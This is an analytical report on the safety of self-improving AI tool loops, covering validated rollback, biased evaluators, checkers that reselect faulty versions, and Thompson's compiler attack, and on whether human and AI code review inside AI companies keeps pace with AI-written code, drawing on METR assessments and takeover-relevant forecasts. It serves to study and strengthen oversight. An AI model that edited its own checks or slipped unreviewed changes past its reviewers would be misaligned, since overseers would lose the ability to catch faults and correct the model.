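A reliable backup does not help if the loop never selects it, as happened in 22 of the 48 access-control runs by Zhang and colleagues. New rules had made it unsafe to reuse a saved permission just because a token's version number had not changed.

In one run, new scoring rules took effect after round 8. A program from round 3 had earned a score of about 0.108 under the old rules but would have scored zero under the new ones. The archive soon contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13, but the loop kept choosing the round 3 program through round 100 because it ranked programs by their old scores. When the researchers updated the scores, the loop switched to the round 13 program before making another edit.

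Updating the scores also improved the programs' ordinary work. After 60 rounds, 43 of the 48 runs with updated scores passed every independent test, compared with 6 of the runs with old scores. These tests used new combinations of events. One of the remaining failures came from a program that saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the shared number, which made an outdated permission for request B look current.

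### Choosing what runs and what to edit

A loop has to choose which program handles users' requests and which one to edit next, and these can be different programs. Zhang and colleagues tested the two choices separately in 72 runs by varying which programs had to pass the tests for the new rules.

| Programs that must pass the new tests | Runs ending with an unsafe program in use | Same, on independent tests |
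|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to edit | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program in use | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the program the model was about to edit gave it a safe starting point but left the unsafe programs in use. Checking the program in use protected users, even when the loop was still editing an unsafe program.

Which version of a program a model edits affects how quickly a loop can repair itself. Zhang and colleagues gave three models six rounds to fix 42 programs that had already failed. When the models edited the failed program, 14 of the 42 runs still ended with an unsafe program. When they edited the original correct program instead, only one did. Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one unsafe program when it edited the failed version and none when it edited the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol left none either way. Returning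 to an early version therefore seems most useful when the model is weak.

### When every new version fails

Rejecting every new version that fails a test can leave a faulty program in use, because many loops keep the current program when they reject its replacements.

In one set of 198 runs, Zhang and colleagues counted 346 rounds in which this rule kept an unsafe program in use, all after full testing had begun. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of them, so better editors can make this rare, but they don't remove the flaw in the rule. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 14 cases in which every option failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made them all safe.

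A loop can avoid this problem with validated rollback, which selects an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pauses if none does. Returning to the last version that passed the old tests is not enough. When Zhang and colleagues tried those versions under the new rules in 72 runs, 20 were unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways.

They also tested what happens when no earlier version is valid. In 24 runs, they added a requirement that made every archived program fail, including the original. The models produced a correct program after one round in 23 runs and after two in the other. During that extra round, the loop that kept its current program ran an unsafe one, while the loop that could pause ran nothing. Pausing prevented unauthorised actions but also stopped the permitted work.

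Checking only the final program can miss such failures. In the set of 198 runs, all 66 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs ended with a correct program, but 39 of them had used an unsafe program at some point.

### The cost of checking

Optimisation still helped under the safer rules. Zhang and colleagues had three models try to make the access-control programs more efficient, mostly by avoiding unnecessary permission checks. They ran each method 288 times, for 12 rounds each time.

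| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Average running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, with full tests from round 4 | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The largest saving came from the method that left 65 unsafe programs, so part of that saving came from skipping necessary checks. Blocking unauthorised actions kept users safe, but 35 of the programs still failed in other ways, such as not completing permitted work.

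These savings exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of requests, testing cost more than the improvements saved. Validated rollback reduced the total cost, including testing, by about 35 per cent at 100 batches per version and about 38 per cent at 10,000. A loop that replaces its tool every hour therefore has less time to recover the cost of testing each version than one that replaces it every month.

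The researchers built small, artificial tasks, usually began with a correct program, and relied on outside rules and tests that they assumed were accurate. A separate, unchanging model made all the edits, so no program improved its own ability to improve. They also tested the approach on airline and retail customer-service tasks, where the results were mixed and gave no clear evidence that authorisation failures became more common. The exact percentages may not apply to other tools, but any loop could have the same problem if it relies on old scores after the rules change, or keeps a faulty program because every alternative failed.

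### Conditions for a safe swap

The experience with compilers, industrial controllers and self-editing programs suggests six conditions for replacing a tool safely:

1. The old version keeps working until the new one has handled realistic requests successfully.
2. The new version cannot change the old version, the tests or the part that switches between them.
3. Every version that might run, including the backup, passes the current tests.
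4. The system has a safe default, such as pausing, for when every version fails.
5. The system can switch back before a fault causes serious harm.
6. The old version can still use the current data, memory and outside services.

Proofs could help with the second condition, but the first usually requires testing in stages. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against "unreviewed hot-swapping". It recommends running the new version without letting it control the outcome (a shadow test), then releasing it to a few users before the rest (a canary release).

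Shadow tests can find rare faults much faster than canary releases. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 requests a day, and the new version makes a serious error on one request in 1,000. Developers would need to test about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error. That would take about 30 days with a canary release to 1 per cent of users, but about seven hours with a shadow test on every request, provided that someone or something recognises the error. But an agent in a shadow test can't send real emails or change real files, so developers need a realistic copy of its surroundings.

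The new version must also preserve what already worked. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's change to its own behaviour only if the change improves performance on the intended task without worsening results on a set of protected cases. The system also retests the accumulated changes together. Changes that are harmless alone can still conflict. For example, one might shorten the agent's log files while another relies on the full logs to find errors.

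### When rollback fails

Restoring old software doesn't reverse what the new software did. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers test their recovery procedure in advance and save everything it needs, including settings, tool versions and the format of the agent's memory. If the agent has changed another system, recovery may require a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, have no such remedy. Developers should identify these actions before enabling a new version and control them more strictly.

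Even changes inside the software can be hard to reverse. *EvoUndo* (2026) points out that when a language model writes a change, there may be no known way to undo it. The right procedure may depend on the system's state, or it may be impossible to express with the available recovery commands. Suppose an agent replaces its detailed memories with short summaries to save space. Restoring the old code will not bring back the details, so the agent needs a copy of its memory from before the change.

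A backup may also take too long to restore. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a search index that became polluted with bad content and took hours to rebuild. Engineers could restore service in minutes, without first repairing the index, by redirecting requests to content they knew was safe.

A faulty version of a self-improving tool may also have built its successors. If a loop makes one version an hour and nobody notices a fault for 30 days, about 720 versions may have inherited it. Developers then need to know which version made each change, and may have to discard or recheck everything the faulty one produced, including training data. Thompson's compiler is the extreme case, since rebuilding with the infected compiler would restore the attack even after the source was fixed.

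If no earlier version works, the only safe choice may be to pause. Pausing is easier for a coding tool than for an aircraft, but a company still needs a way to repair the tool without using it. It could keep an unrelated coding tool, or programmers who can make the repairs themselves.

Rollback is least reliable when the checker is damaged, because a bad checker can choose the faulty version again. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulated an evaluator that overrates new versions. A simple acceptance rule allowed no harmful updates in 3,000 runs when the bias was 0.10, but when the bias was 0.25, 2,997 of 3,000 runs had at least one. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 did not help, because a larger sample measures a biased score more precisely without removing the bias. The paper's stricter rule allowed no harmful updates in any of these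 simulations, but with 5,000 samples it often missed good ones.

Developers should therefore restore the checker first, from a copy that the tool could not edit, and test it on versions they know to be good or bad. They can then use it to recheck the archive and choose which version to run. If they restore the tool while the checker is still damaged, the loop may soon replace the working version with the faulty one.

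## Whether checking keeps pace inside AI companies

A damaged checking program is easy to restore from a clean copy, but people still do much of the checking in an AI company, and they can't be copied. Meanwhile, the company's models write more of the code for the next models every few months. Unless people can also check faster, each change will get less attention.

### Eight times as much code

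By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. But the number of lines still matters to reviewers, because a useless line takes as long to read as a useful one. An engineer who spends an hour a day reading 200 lines of colleagues' code has 18 seconds for each line. If 1,600 lines arrive instead, the engineer has about 2 seconds for each line in the same hour.

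The increase was also sudden, as code per person more than tripled in half a year. According to a METR note by Kwa (2026), it was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Hiring more engineers doesn't solve the problem, because each new engineer also writes code that needs review. Favaro and Clark report that, besides the bottleneck in code review, staff have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

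### A third of the bugs

Anthropic has responded by having Claude also automatically review every proposed code change before it can merge. This is a real improvement, because the reviewer would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs, which everyone had missed at the time.

A reviewer that stops a third of incidents is a small gain next to an eightfold rise in output. If each line were as likely as before to cause an incident, there would be eight times as many incidents without the reviewer and about 5.3 times as many with it. To keep incidents at their old level even with the reviewer, each line would have to be about 80 per cent less likely to cause one. The calculation is crude because much of the extra code may be in places where a bug does little harm. But it also assumes that people still catch as many bugs per line as before, which is optimistic if they have far less time for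 each line.

Those past bugs also seem to have come mostly from human engineers. Claude now reviews code that Claude wrote, and it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. Anthropic gives no separate figure for bugs in code that Claude wrote.

Claude's code may need less checking than it used to. Many of Anthropic's staff thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent, and staff correct it or take over from it less often than a year ago.

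Fewer corrections could also mean that people are checking less. A Claude model judges these sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. An engineer who stopped looking for mistakes would make fewer corrections, so the measured success rate could rise even if the code were no better. The published figures cannot separate the two explanations.

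Some checking does not require anyone to read the code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. The drop in the error count was good evidence that the fixes worked. This kind of check can keep up with any amount of code, but it only covers the kinds of faults that someone is already counting.

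### How much faster the research goes

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to each other. Kwa estimates the difference with a standard economic formula:

growth in a researcher's output = Mᵝ

M is the factor by which the amount of code grows, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with coding and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

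The estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same eightfold rise. Over a plausible range, the answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91. It is more sensitive to what the new code is worth:

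| Assumption about the new code | Growth in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | about 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code more than critical code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| As above, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

The last row uses a rough estimate from an early METR trial. Kwa's own central figure is about 2.5, though other METR staff disagree with the analysis. It could be too high if researchers now write a lot of code that barely helps, such as a visual task map that nobody would have bothered to make by hand, or too low if AI also speeds up the rest of their work.

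Staff's own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

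In a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's agents. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the results would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Trials like this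 are the most trustworthy way to measure the effect of these tools, but they are getting harder to run as people come to depend on the tools.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

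It is less certain what caused the increase than that it happened. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

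A 12-fold gain for researchers and a doubling for the company can both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to produce the doubling. Models improve through better algorithms and more training computation, so if computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary gain at about 10-fold.

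Other estimates of the labour gain needed to double the rate of progress range from 3.5 times, using a formula that Kwa cites, to about 40 times, implied by Anthropic's earlier estimate. Because these estimates vary so widely, even a perfectly accurate survey of researchers' productivity would not show how fast the models are improving.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold details that could help competitors. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That split would have been one of the most direct signs of whether safety work, including checking, was getting its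 share of the company's growing resources.

### Better at the work than at judging it

A company could avoid the shortage of human reviewers if its models became good judges of each other's work. So far, models have improved most at work that a computer can grade. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

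METR's results for public models show the same pattern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

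METR also gave models work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result matters more for self-improvement, because a company that wanted AI to check AI would need it to design evaluations. But one poor result does not show how fast the skill is improving, and models have gone from useless to competent at other tasks within a year.

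Automatic checking probably explains the gap, since Epoch AI found the faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on graded answers.

Anthropic has tried to measure models' research judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. The models could therefore help a researcher who had gone wrong, but a researcher who always followed their advice would often have abandoned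 a better plan, so someone still has to judge when to follow it.

OpenAI also wants AI systems that do research. When GPT-6 Astra launched, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the model was finally the "Automated AI Research Intern" he wanted. Other people choose and check an intern's work, so an intern adds to the reviewers' load. OpenAI also reported that the share of research computing used by its coding models had grown a hundredfold. That figure measures how much the company uses the models, and neither it nor Pachocki's remark shows how much of the resulting work was correct.

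### Reviews that arrive late

Outside reviewers also have trouble keeping up. METR reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because other evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. That reason will stop applying as models improve.

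The next report, in August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated roughly when AI doubles its pace.

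METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, thinks the company has now crossed it. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

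METR published that review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered. Time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is slightly less than sixteen weeks, so by the time the public could read an independent opinion on July's models, newer ones could probably do tasks about twice as long.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

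This was a large change from August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 per cent chance of such a system before 2029. The new forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

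The forecast depends on that estimate, which is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before, and if AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the speed-up, it would be adding less than 25 per cent to the old pace. The estimate also describes one company's progress on well-specified tasks, while replacing every human researcher would require judgement that models still lack. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions.

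Their record also suggests some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75. But other forecasters have been too conservative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

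Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in AI development over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. Human review would slow a company only if the company waited for its reviewers. If it instead merged more changes that nobody had read, development could accelerate as forecast, but with more hidden faults in the systems that build the next models.

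### What companies could publish

Better productivity figures would help. Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the wording of its staff survey, how long respondents spent answering, and precise estimates from its leaders. METR recommends larger samples, finer answer options and indicators that give earlier warning. Kwa wants data on the quality of the new code. Figures on how researchers now divide their time would also narrow his estimate.

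These figures would show how fast output is growing, but not whether checking keeps up. For that, companies could publish three things each quarter:

- the share of merged changes that a person read, and the hours people spent reading them
- the number of serious faults found after merging, per thousand changes, with separate figures for human and AI authors
- the share of deliberately planted faults that the whole review process caught

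The last of these, the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, is the most informative, because the number of faults found after merging can fall simply if people stop looking. It is also practical, since planting 400 faults each quarter would give a company about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 50 per cent between two quarters. The faults would have to resemble the ones Claude makes, including subtle ones in the code that trains and tests new models, and the reviewers, human or AI, must not know which changes contain them. The company would remove every planted fault before the code went into use.

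If the catch rate stayed level while code per engineer kept rising, checking would be keeping pace, even if AI did most of the checking. If the rate fell, the company would know to merge code more slowly or improve its reviewers before the missed faults reached another generation. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors, but they could learn almost nothing from a catch rate about how to train a better model.
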